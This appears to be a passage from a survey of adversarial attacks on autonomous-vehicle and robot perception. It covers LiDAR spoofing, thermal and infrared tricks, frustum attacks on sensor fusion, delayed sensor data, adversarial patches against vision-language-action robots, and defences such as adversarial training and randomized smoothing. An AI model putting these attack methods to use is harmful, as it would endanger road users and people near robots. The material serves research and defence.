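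In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Karame, Zielinski and colleagues (2026) shine infrared light through a film onto an object, without touching the camera. A camera with no infrared filter then records a pattern that people cannot see. The attack is black-box but requires seeing the model's scores. Like the first LiDAR attack on a driving model, it depends on both a false sensor reading and a weakness the model has learned. An infrared filter would stop the attack by removing the pattern, and a model that ignored the pattern would, in principle, also stop it.

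### Physics, signal processing and learning

The success rates below are not comparable because each measures something different. The table is more useful for showing where the error occurs and under what conditions researchers produced it.

| Attack | Where the error arises | Distance and speed | Result | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing objects from LiDAR | Physics of the sensor | Up to 110 m; 60 km/h | At least 96% success | Line of sight and a tracking system; scan timing if the sensor uses fingerprints |
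| Repeating pattern, stereo camera | Signal processing, and learned versions of it | Up to 40 km/h in simulation | Up to 20 m too far or 12 m too near | A pattern on the obstacle |
| Pulsed light, HDR camera | Signal processing | 2 m; stationary | 50% of frames at least 80% darker than in steady light (iPhone) | Line of sight, low light |
| Heat lamp hiding a pedestrian | Signal processing | From 50 m; 40 km/h | 43% to 100% missed | A heat source in view |
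| Heat during calibration | Signal processing | 0.5 to 3 m, then a drive at 40 km/h | At least 55% to 92% success, depending on the camera | A heat source close by at about the right time |
| Sticker on the lens | Learning | On the camera | 49.6% success | The lens and the classifier |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the second column. A false pedestrian in a thermal image registers as an obstacle only if a detector identifies it as one, and detectors differ. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three thermal cameras with each of three detectors, so their results give some idea of how much the camera and the detector each contribute. When the lamp hid a pedestrian at 40 km/h, changing the detector made little difference on the Boson and the T2S, but switching to the XK-C130 camera substantially reduced the misses. For ghosts in motion, all the images came from one camera,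 and the success rate ranged from 24% to 76% depending on the detector.

The appropriate repair depends on the stage. Better equalisation in the same thermal cameras reduced the fall in the detectors' average precision from 50% to 4%, without retraining the detectors. Comparing different kinds of sensors might catch many of these errors, unless the attacker has also reached the other sensors. A certificate for the model would not help much, because the heat source in the worked example changed the pedestrian's brightness by 184 out of 255, 23 times the limit of 8 used in most experiments on photographs.

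## Tests of objects, fused sensors and complete systems

A wrong sensor reading causes harm only when a vehicle or robot acts on it. When the heat lamp hid a pedestrian from three detectors, those detectors were not steering the car that carried the cameras. If they had been, another sensor might still have detected the pedestrian, or the software might have kept a record of one from a moment earlier. Researchers have also tested whether deceptions developed on a computer still work with a physical object, against a system with a second sensor, and when the system controls the brakes and steering.

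### Objects that mislead a model from many viewpoints

The perturbations in the experiments on photographs were exact changes to pixel values. Printing such a picture and photographing the print alters those values, because the printer cannot reproduce every colour, the lens blurs neighbouring pixels together, and a slight movement shifts the pattern across the camera's grid.

The linear argument gives a rough estimate of how much misalignment weakens an attack. Suppose the signs of a linear model's weights vary unpredictably from pixel to pixel. If the print moves sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight, and about half the changes now work against the attacker. The perturbation then does no better than a random one, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is about 55 times weaker than the aligned perturbation.

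Jiajun Lu and colleagues (2017) tested a network on photographs of perturbed stop signs taken from various distances and angles. The network classified most of the photographs correctly, and the researchers concluded that such perturbations posed little threat to self-driving cars.

Anish Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by building the variation into the search. They looked for a perturbation δ that maximises

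$$E_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x+\delta))\big],$$

where t is one way of viewing the object (an angle, a distance, a level of light, some camera noise) and T is the range of views the attacker expects. The search resembles projected gradient descent, but each step follows the average gradient over several random views. Details that help from one angle and hurt from another cancel out, so what survives is whatever misleads the model from most angles.

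A perturbation designed to work across many views has less effect in each one. In the worst case, the weights' signs in one view are unrelated to those in the next. For 100 views of a CIFAR-10 picture, the best compromise then moves the total by only about 8% as much as a perturbation made for a single view could. That is still four times the effect of a random perturbation, and the compromise works in nearly all 100 views. The attacker needs larger changes to make up for the lost strength, which is one reason adversarial objects usually carry visible patterns.

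Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern on its shell and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 out of 100. In the same year, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

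These experiments showed that a physical object can carry an engineered perturbation. They are weaker evidence about driving, because the researchers had full knowledge of the classifier, and the sign classifier only had to label a cropped image of a sign, not find the sign in a street scene.

### What a second sensor was expected to catch

Sensor fusion uses several sensors to build one account of the surroundings. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model that produces a list of objects, and software merges the lists. In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data, or features from inside the networks, before any model has detected objects. A network can then combine faint cues from the camera and the LiDAR. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that Baidu's driving software Apollo and the open-source Autoware merge finished results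 by fixed rules, which engineers find easier to debug.

Fusion looked like a good defence because most attacks affect only one kind of sensor. A sticker changes an object's colours but barely moves its LiDAR points, and a laser that adds points to a LiDAR's data does not put a car in the camera image. As long as the attacker leaves one sensor alone, some rule for combining the data could in principle still give the correct result.

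It is hard to choose a rule for handling disagreements between sensors, because a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. If the camera shows an empty road and the LiDAR reports a car, an attacker may have added a fake car to the LiDAR data or hidden a real one from the camera. If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can cause needless braking by deceiving one sensor, but must deceive both to hide a real obstacle. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a real one by deceiving either sensor, but must deceive both to cause needless braking.

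### Attacks on fused sensors

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested a case that favors fusion. They added false LiDAR points to recordings from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR data from German roads, without regard to what the camera showed. Three of the four fusion algorithms generally accepted the false object less than 5% of the time. The fourth accepted it more often, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

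Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points in line with a real car. Like the attack with lenses, this one relies on the fact that a single picture does not fix an object's distance. False points anywhere in the pyramid of space in front of or behind the car fall inside its outline in the picture, so they seem consistent with the camera data. The researchers call this a frustum attack, after the geometric name for a truncated pyramid. The attacker needs to know roughly where the car is, but needs no knowledge of the model.

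All eight tested algorithms were vulnerable, including three that use only LiDAR. In one example, adding 20 scattered points 7 metres behind a car made the algorithm report a car at the false position and none at the true one, even though the real car had 238 points. When the real car was 15 to 40 metres away, the attack could produce a false detection in nearly every case. A case counted as a success if any of the many combinations of distance and number of points worked, so this figure doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

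The evidence comes from more than 75 million simulated attacks and a small physical demonstration. In the demonstration, a laser moved a cluster of false points back and forth behind a target car, but both the laser and the LiDAR under attack were stationary.

Frustum attacks do not alter the camera's images. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a single object that would fool both sensors. They altered its shape because shape affects both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's points. Starting from digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, they searched for small changes of shape that made both detectors miss the object. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered it.

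With the objects inserted digitally into 100 KITTI scenes, the attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of them, depending on the object and the pair of detectors. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8%, as random perturbations are usually much less effective than chosen ones. Averaging over positions, as Athalye and colleagues had done, raised the cone's success rate at various distances from about 80% to 96%.

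The physical tests were more limited. On a real road, a car's LiDAR model detected an ordinary 75-centimetre box in 84 of 99 frames and an altered cube in 1 of 108, but this test used no camera. To test both sensors, the researchers built a miniature road and a cone at less than a sixth of full size. The detectors found the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and missed the altered one at 18. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detectors, but toy cars made for one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not test fusion by neural network.

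Adding radar does not necessarily restore the safeguard. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with a camera, LiDAR and radar. Two small objects carried by drones continuously hid another vehicle from the car's perception system. Each object had separate features for the three sensors, and an offline simulation supplied the objects' positions. The vehicle counted as detected if any one sensor found it, so the attack had to defeat all three. This experiment is the best physical evidence that one kind of object can defeat three kinds of sensor, though an attacker on a public road would have to keep the drones in the right places as the traffic moved.

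The opposite attack aims to make two sensors detect the same nonexistent object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes an attacker who projects infrared light for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR. Khan and Hasan simulated this attack without building either device. They pasted pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes and added matching clusters of LiDAR points. The detector accepted 342 of the phantoms, or 85.5%.

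The result is weak evidence about fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only algorithm. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches camera features to the points before detection, but they report no run with the false points alone, so readers cannot tell whether the pasted pictures contributed anything. Developers train LiDAR detectors to recognize realistic car-shaped clusters of points, so accepting one is expected behaviour.

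### Genuine data at the wrong time

An attacker can also defeat fusion without falsifying any measurements. Fusion software pairs each camera picture with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest. If the LiDAR data arrive late or carry the wrong timestamp, the software combines data from two different moments. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this attack called DejaVu. It requires access to the vehicle's internal network, so it is more like an ordinary computer intrusion than like shining a laser at a sensor.

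Tests of two fusion models with delayed sensor data measured detection by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms. On KITTI, delaying the LiDAR by a single frame cut one model's score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera by up to five frames hardly changed it. The second model, tested on recordings from Boston and Singapore, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with late LiDAR, to 82.2 with a late camera, and to 9.6 with both late.

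These drops probably overstate how much the models failed to detect. KITTI's LiDAR scans about ten times a second, so a car that approaches at 10 metres per second gets one metre closer between frames. If the model draws a box of the right size for a 4-metre car, but one metre behind the car's current position, that box and the correct one share 3 metres out of a combined 5, an overlap of 60%. KITTI's usual rule for cars requires 70%, so the car would count as missed. It is also odd that the second model scored almost the same with delays of one frame and five, since an older scan should do more harm.

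Tracking, by contrast, depended more on the timing of the camera than of the LiDAR. A camera delay of three frames reduced a standard tracking score from 82.1 to 22.1, while LiDAR delays made little difference. When both streams were five frames late, the score stayed at 80.9, even though the tracker's output was about half a second out of date. The score evidently measures whether the streams match, not whether a car could use them to drive safely.

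### How a false object gains credibility

A single false detection seldom changes how a vehicle drives. Driving software links detections from successive frames into tracks, which record where each object is and how it is moving. The software can keep a track through a few missed frames and ignore a detection that appears only once. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, independently of the other frames, it would hide the object in 20 consecutive frames only 12% of the time. The true figure could be far higher, because an object that evades detection in one frame looks much the same in the next.

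Yunhan Jia and colleagues (2020) found in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* that attacks that only suppressed detections had to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect tracking. The tracker's memory protects against brief errors but can also preserve a false one, so an attack designed to give an existing track a false motion needed only about three frames to succeed nearly every time.

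Hallyburton and colleagues found the same with frustum attacks. A filter in their tracker rejected detections too far from an object's predicted position, so the attacker moved the false points gradually. In a simulated one-second attack, five false clusters made a car ahead appear to accelerate away. Cruise control that relied on this track would speed up towards a car that had not moved off.

A later paper explains why one compromised sensor can outweigh another that is working. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, assume that an intruder has tampered with the LiDAR and can rewrite the distances in its data, but has no access to the other sensors. Many trackers keep a score L for each track, and convert it to the probability that the object is real:

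$$P = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}.$$

Each matching detection raises L. Each failure to detect the object adds log(1 − D), a negative number, where D is the probability that the sensor would detect a real object. Suppose the camera should detect a car 90% of the time. Each frame in which it detects nothing then lowers L by 2.3. If each false LiDAR detection adds 3, L still rises by 0.7 per frame, and after five frames the estimated probability that the object is real rises from 50% to 97%. The camera contradicts the LiDAR in every frame, but the software only lowers L and does not treat the disagreement as a warning.

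The researchers compared four designs on 36 KITTI scenes. The first used only LiDAR, and the second combined camera and LiDAR detections in the ordinary way. The third added a monitor that rejects a track when the two sensors' scores differ too much. The fourth estimated distances from the camera image as well, tracked objects separately for each sensor, and then compared the tracks. In the table, a scene counts as unsafe if the attack made the vehicle's software detect a danger that did not exist.

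| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object: unsafe scenes | 97% | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Real object moved along the line of sight: unsafe scenes | 65% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Recent data replayed in reverse: unsafe scenes | 36% | 44% | 17% | 14% |
| Object removed: extra missed tracks per frame | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

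Ordinary fusion helped a good deal against a crude false object but hardly at all against one in line with a real car, as the frustum argument predicts. In the last row, where the attacker removed a real object from the LiDAR data, ordinary fusion usually kept track of it through the camera. The two designs that reject disagreement gave up this protection against hidden objects in order to guard against false ones. They treated the camera's detection as false and discarded the real object.

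The safety figures do not reflect this drawback because they cover only cases where the software perceives danger in a safe scene, and a hidden pedestrian causes the opposite error. *What Would Trojans Do?* also reports safety-critical incidents for the fourth design at under 5% for all attacks, but its own results show 14% for reversed data.

### From a wrong track to a wrong action

Even a confirmed false track may have no effect if the planner would have done the same thing without it. To find out, researchers run a closed-loop test, in which the software's output drives the vehicle and the vehicle's movement changes what the sensors record next. Most do this in a simulator because it is safer and cheaper.

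Cao and colleagues put their altered cone on a simulated single-lane road and had Apollo drive towards it at 30 km/h. Apollo hit the cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. Neither detector registered the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker had no detections to work from. This shows convincingly that the error can pass through the whole system. The repeated runs add less evidence than their number suggests, because they used the same cone, road and speed and differed only slightly in timing and path.

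*What Would Trojans Do?* describes attacks that intercept LiDAR data on its way to a newer version of Apollo in the Carla simulator. A false object made the car brake hard on a clear road, and replaying recent scans in reverse made it hit a stopped car. Shahriar and colleagues fed old LiDAR scans to Autoware on a simulated map of a Tokyo district. In one scenario, the car missed an oncoming truck and collided with it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already gone. The old scans also caused errors in the software's estimate of the car's position, and the car ran into a kerb. Both papers report individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures would occur.

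The frustum attack on Apollo also ended in emergency braking, but the test was open-loop. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded a normal drive, altered the recording, ran Apollo on it, and then replayed the resulting commands in the simulator. They argue that this is adequate because the commands matched the original drive until Apollo braked. Once the braking began, though, the recording no longer showed what the sensors would have measured, so the test cannot establish whether Apollo would have recovered. They had also hoped to make Apollo swerve, but found that it could barely do so even when they gave it accurate data about a car heading straight for it.

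The best counterweight to these results is *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested well-known attacks that hide stop signs from a detector, this time in a complete driving system. None of the attacks caused a traffic violation. The attackers had tuned their patterns to signs of the wrong apparent sizes and had not considered when a car must start to brake. A pattern that works only at close range, for instance, comes too late if the car has already begun to stop. When Wang and colleagues designed the attack around the whole system, the violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since it started from zero.

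So a high success rate against a detector predicts little about driving, in either direction. Tracking and planning can absorb a deception that ignores them, and pass on one designed with them in mind. The fusion studies also leave a gap between physical realism and complete systems:

| Attack | Furthest physical test | Furthest simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape hidden from camera and LiDAR | Full-size cube, LiDAR only; miniature cone, both sensors | Collisions in a closed loop |
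| False points in line with a real car | Laser and LiDAR both stationary | Emergency braking in a replay |
| Objects hidden from three sensors | Perception on a real test car | Calculation of the objects' positions |
| Delayed or mislabelled data | Three small computers on a bench | Collisions and needless braking in a closed loop |
| Falsified LiDAR data | None | Collision and emergency braking in a closed loop |
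| Matching camera and LiDAR phantoms | None | Detection in single frames |

No real vehicle braked or crashed because of the attack in any of these studies. Tests on cars sold to the public are a separate body of evidence, since those cars run different software and researchers have less access to it.

### Choosing a sequence of deceptions

All of these attackers choose a deception in advance. An attacker with continuing influence over a vehicle's sensors could instead choose at each moment, based on what the vehicle is doing. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) models these choices as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions in which each action affects the probability of what happens next.

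They start from the vehicle's high-level software, which many developers write as a state machine. At any time the car is in one state, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating, parking or stopped, and each action either keeps it there or moves it to another. The attacker knows this structure but not the details of the models. In state s, the attacker picks an action a† and tries to fool the models into taking it, which works with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car behaves normally and takes action a with probability P(a|s). The chance that the car ends up in state s′ is therefore

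$$\tilde T(s,a^\dagger,s') = \alpha_{s,a^\dagger}\,\mathbb{1}[a^\dagger \to s'] + (1-\alpha_{s,a^\dagger})\sum_{a} P(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[a \to s'],$$

where each 𝟙 equals 1 if the action leads to s′ and 0 if it does not. The attacker earns a reward for reaching a target state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a later reward worth less. Standard methods then find the best action for every state. Choi and colleagues call the result an attack policy, and have written software, CP-ATK, to compute it.

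An invented example shows why the best first move depends on what comes after it. A car is keeping its lane, and an attacker wants it to stop. One route goes through decelerating. The first deception works 80% of the time and the second only 10%. The other route goes through parking, where the chances are 30% and then 90%. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the car in the same state, so that the attacker can try again. An attempt that works with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, and the two routes take

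$$\frac{1}{0.8}+\frac{1}{0.1}=11.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{0.3}+\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 4.44$$

steps. The easier first deception leads to the slower route. The second route is also better for an attacker in a hurry, with a 27% chance of success in the minimum two steps against 8%. With γ = 0.9, the average discounted reward for a first arrival is 0.65 against 0.42.

A tester who compared only the two first deceptions would fix the 80% step and leave the faster route open. The sensors involved in the second step may not be in use when the attacker makes the first choice. Choi and colleagues make this point with a similar car, although at one stage they write that the attacker prefers the route with the smaller chance of success, which must be a slip.

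Their car also shows that the same false detection can lead to different actions in two cars with identical sensors, depending on how the planning software handles hazards. If the software tends to slow down, a small phantom obstacle makes the car begin to stop. If it tends to overtake, the car drives round the phantom, and the attacker would need to fake a blockage across several lanes to stop it.

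Choi and colleagues present this model as work in progress and have not tried it on a running system. Somebody has to measure the success probabilities it uses, and the model assumes they stay fixed. It also assumes that a failed deception has no effect, whereas a real one might push the car into some third action. An attack that fails in one frame will often fail in the next for the same reason, so the expected numbers of steps in the example are probably too low. These limitations don't affect the basic argument, but they mean the model cannot yet predict how long an attack on a particular car would take.

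### Robots controlled by one model

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of a separate detector, tracker and planner. The model takes a camera picture and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movement. For a robot arm, this output is typically seven numbers that set the change in the hand's position and angle and whether the gripper is open. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. An engineered perturbation can therefore change the robot's movement without first creating a false object that survives tracking, but it has to keep working as the arm changes the camera's view.

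In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view. They designed some patches to disrupt the robot arm's movement in any way, and others to push it along a path the attacker had chosen. In simulated tasks, the patches reduced the success rate by up to 100%. The researchers also tried the attack in physical settings.

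*FreezeVLA* (Xin Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pictures designed to stop a robot from acting at all. They made models ignore instructions and stay still in 76.2% of cases on average, across three models and four sets of tasks. One picture could work against many different instructions. A motionless arm is often the safe outcome, but not if it is holding something over a person.

Task failure alone doesn't show how strong an attack is, because these models also fail easily under benign conditions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Senyu Fei and colleagues (2025) found that modest changes to things such as the camera's position or the arm's starting pose cut success from 95% to below 30%. An adversarial patch may therefore cause failure partly because it is an unfamiliar object in the picture. Comparing it with an ordinary sticker of the same size and position would separate the effect of unfamiliarity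 from that of the patch's design. Steering the arm along a chosen path is stronger evidence than making it fail, since an unfamiliar object would be unlikely to produce that path by chance.

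## Trials of defences

Most of the systems in these experiments had no defence designed for the attack they faced. Researchers have worked on such defences for more than a decade and have measured progress mainly on small photographs, where an ordinary network correctly classifies about 95% of untouched images and almost none of the attacked ones. They have narrowed that gap considerably for attackers who change every pixel slightly. There is much less evidence on attackers who use stickers, lasers or lamps.

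### Training on attacked inputs

The worst-case average from the first section becomes a training method once a computer tries to minimise it. If θ stands for the network's parameters, Mądry and colleagues set out to solve

$$\min_\theta\ E\big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\,\big].$$

This is a min-max problem: the attacker controls the inner maximum and the developer the outer minimum. Adversarial training alternates between the two:

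1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run projected gradient descent on each image, to find a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss.
3. Replace each image with its perturbed version, but keep the correct label.
4. Calculate how the loss on the perturbed images depends on the parameters, and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it.
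5. Move to the next batch and search again, because the old perturbations may no longer fool the changed network.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the best perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if step 2 has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues note that a very low worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds, but projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss does not by itself provide that guarantee.

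The earlier example with one coarse and one very precise reading shows the effect of this training. The coarse reading averages 1.0 for the positive class and the precise one 0.1, and the attacker can shift each by 0.2. Under attack, a unit of weight on the coarse reading adds 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the average total, while a unit on the precise reading adds 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The best robust classifier therefore ignores the precise reading. This raises accuracy under attack from 8% to 79% but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from 98.7% to 84%.

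The search in step 2 requires a lot of computation. With the usual ten steps of projected gradient descent, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training for longer can also reduce robustness. In one example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network's robust accuracy on new images jumped after 100 passes through the data, when the size of the parameter adjustments first dropped, and then fell significantly as training continued.

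### Defences that failed under new attacks

Researchers have published many alternatives that require less computation, often with impressive robust accuracy. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, so a weak attack makes any defence look good. Inventors also usually test their own defences.

A defence may round each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The defence scores well in the test, even though a change of 8 can still push most values to a neighbouring multiple and the network behind the rounding is no more robust than before. (MNIST is an exception, because rounding does help there.) A competent tester calculates the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Defences that alter the picture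 at random cause a similar problem because the gradient differs on every run. Testers handle this by averaging over many runs, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over viewpoints for their printed turtle.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the other partly, but adversarial training withstood their attacks.

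Some defences failed for reasons other than hidden gradients. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Defense-GAN, which rebuilt each image without the fine-grained noise that most adversarial examples contain. It resisted attack until another team defeated it by warping images with larger-scale changes.

By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then defeated 13 published defences whose inventors had tested them this way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found no single attack strategy that worked on every defence. Many of the inventors had adapted a standard attack to only part of their defence, or had made the attack so complicated that its search for a successful input got stuck. The successful attacks were often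 simpler and targeted whatever the defence depended on most.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a partial remedy in the same year with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies reported in the original publications.

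The lowest entries on the RobustBench leaderboard show why defences need outside testing. For CIFAR-10, it lists four published defences with 89% to 94% normal accuracy but only 0% to 1.35% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One network scored 71.28% against it, but 64.20% once testers added perturbations computed on the network it was built from. MeanSparse scored 75.28%, which would have put it first, but an attack that bypassed its gradient-hiding step reduced the figure to 73.10%. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, and its maintainers invite outsiders to find lower figures.

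### Robust accuracy and its price

The table shows results for changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, as they stood in April 2026.

| Network | Images | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best on the leaderboard | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best on the leaderboard | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

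On CIFAR-10, the difference between normal and robust accuracy has shrunk from 95 percentage points to 20. Much of the improvement came from more training data, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory would suggest. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic photographs, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. With 100 classes instead of ten, the difference is still 33 points, according to RobustBench.

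*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher result, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network with built-in randomness and no adversarial training. The test used the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, which averages each gradient over 20 runs. Twenty may be enough, but random defences have often looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them, so the result isn't yet comparable with the older entries.

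The ordinary network in the table is only one point more accurate than the best robust one, which understates the accuracy lost to robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with better reference points. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right, so the leading robust network makes nearly 13 times as many errors when nobody is attacking. That comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to the training itself, since the best classifiers also have better designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4 instead of 8. Bunzel had to use a similar design for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

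Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the lower accuracy of robust models might not be a bad thing, because it may be a more realistic estimate of what a model can do with the features people use. That is a fair point about benchmarks, but a car that processes millions of unaltered frames for every manipulated one still makes the extra errors. In robotics, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) also found a significant loss of accuracy, although larger models lost less, and it suggests that even larger ones might close the gap. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically 60% to 70% confident when they are right, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. Software that ignores detections below a confidence threshold would therefore need a new threshold.

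### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to learn how the loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, their formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. The formula helped them choose the size of the network that now leads the table, which gives it some credibility. It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time.

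To find out why accuracy should level off at 90%, three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some showed a different object distinctly. Assuming people would classify all test images outside the 2,629 correctly, average human accuracy is 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Without the invalid images, which don't count as adversarial examples, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%, against an estimated 96.5% for people.

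The study tested only three people, all members of the research team, and the attack targeted a network rather than the people. Still, the study shows that part of the remaining gap comes from the test, and that a budget of 8 sometimes disrupts human vision more than researchers had assumed.

Other studies also find that scale helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti et al. (2024) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training, and had trouble reproducing some of the top results exactly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models with visible changes such as geometric overlays. By their fitted formula, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images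 lowers the attacks' success rate from about 36% to 23%, though some of this drop is due to the larger models that are usually trained on larger data sets.

The outlook may be better for text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a spam classifier needs before a strong attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The amount fell from 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When the training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so the quality of the search in step 2 mattered more than scale. However, attacks on text replace whole words or fragments, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for cameras.

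### Proofs from random noise

A certificate also covers attacks nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained one for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs an ordinary classifier on the noisy image, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer. This vote provides the protection, because the share of runs giving each answer can change only gradually as the input changes. Adding noise to a single run is no defence, as the worked example with ten thousand weak readings showed.

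Let p₁ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer and p₂ the share for the runner-up. The vote cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives a simpler and slightly more cautious version, which assumes that every losing vote goes to the runner-up. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

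Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies of a picture are classified as "stop sign". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, and a perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud by r. In the worst case, the "stop sign" region ends at a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, and the cloud moves directly towards it. The share of copies classified as "stop sign" is then Φ(2.33 − r/0.5), which stays above one half until r reaches 1.16.

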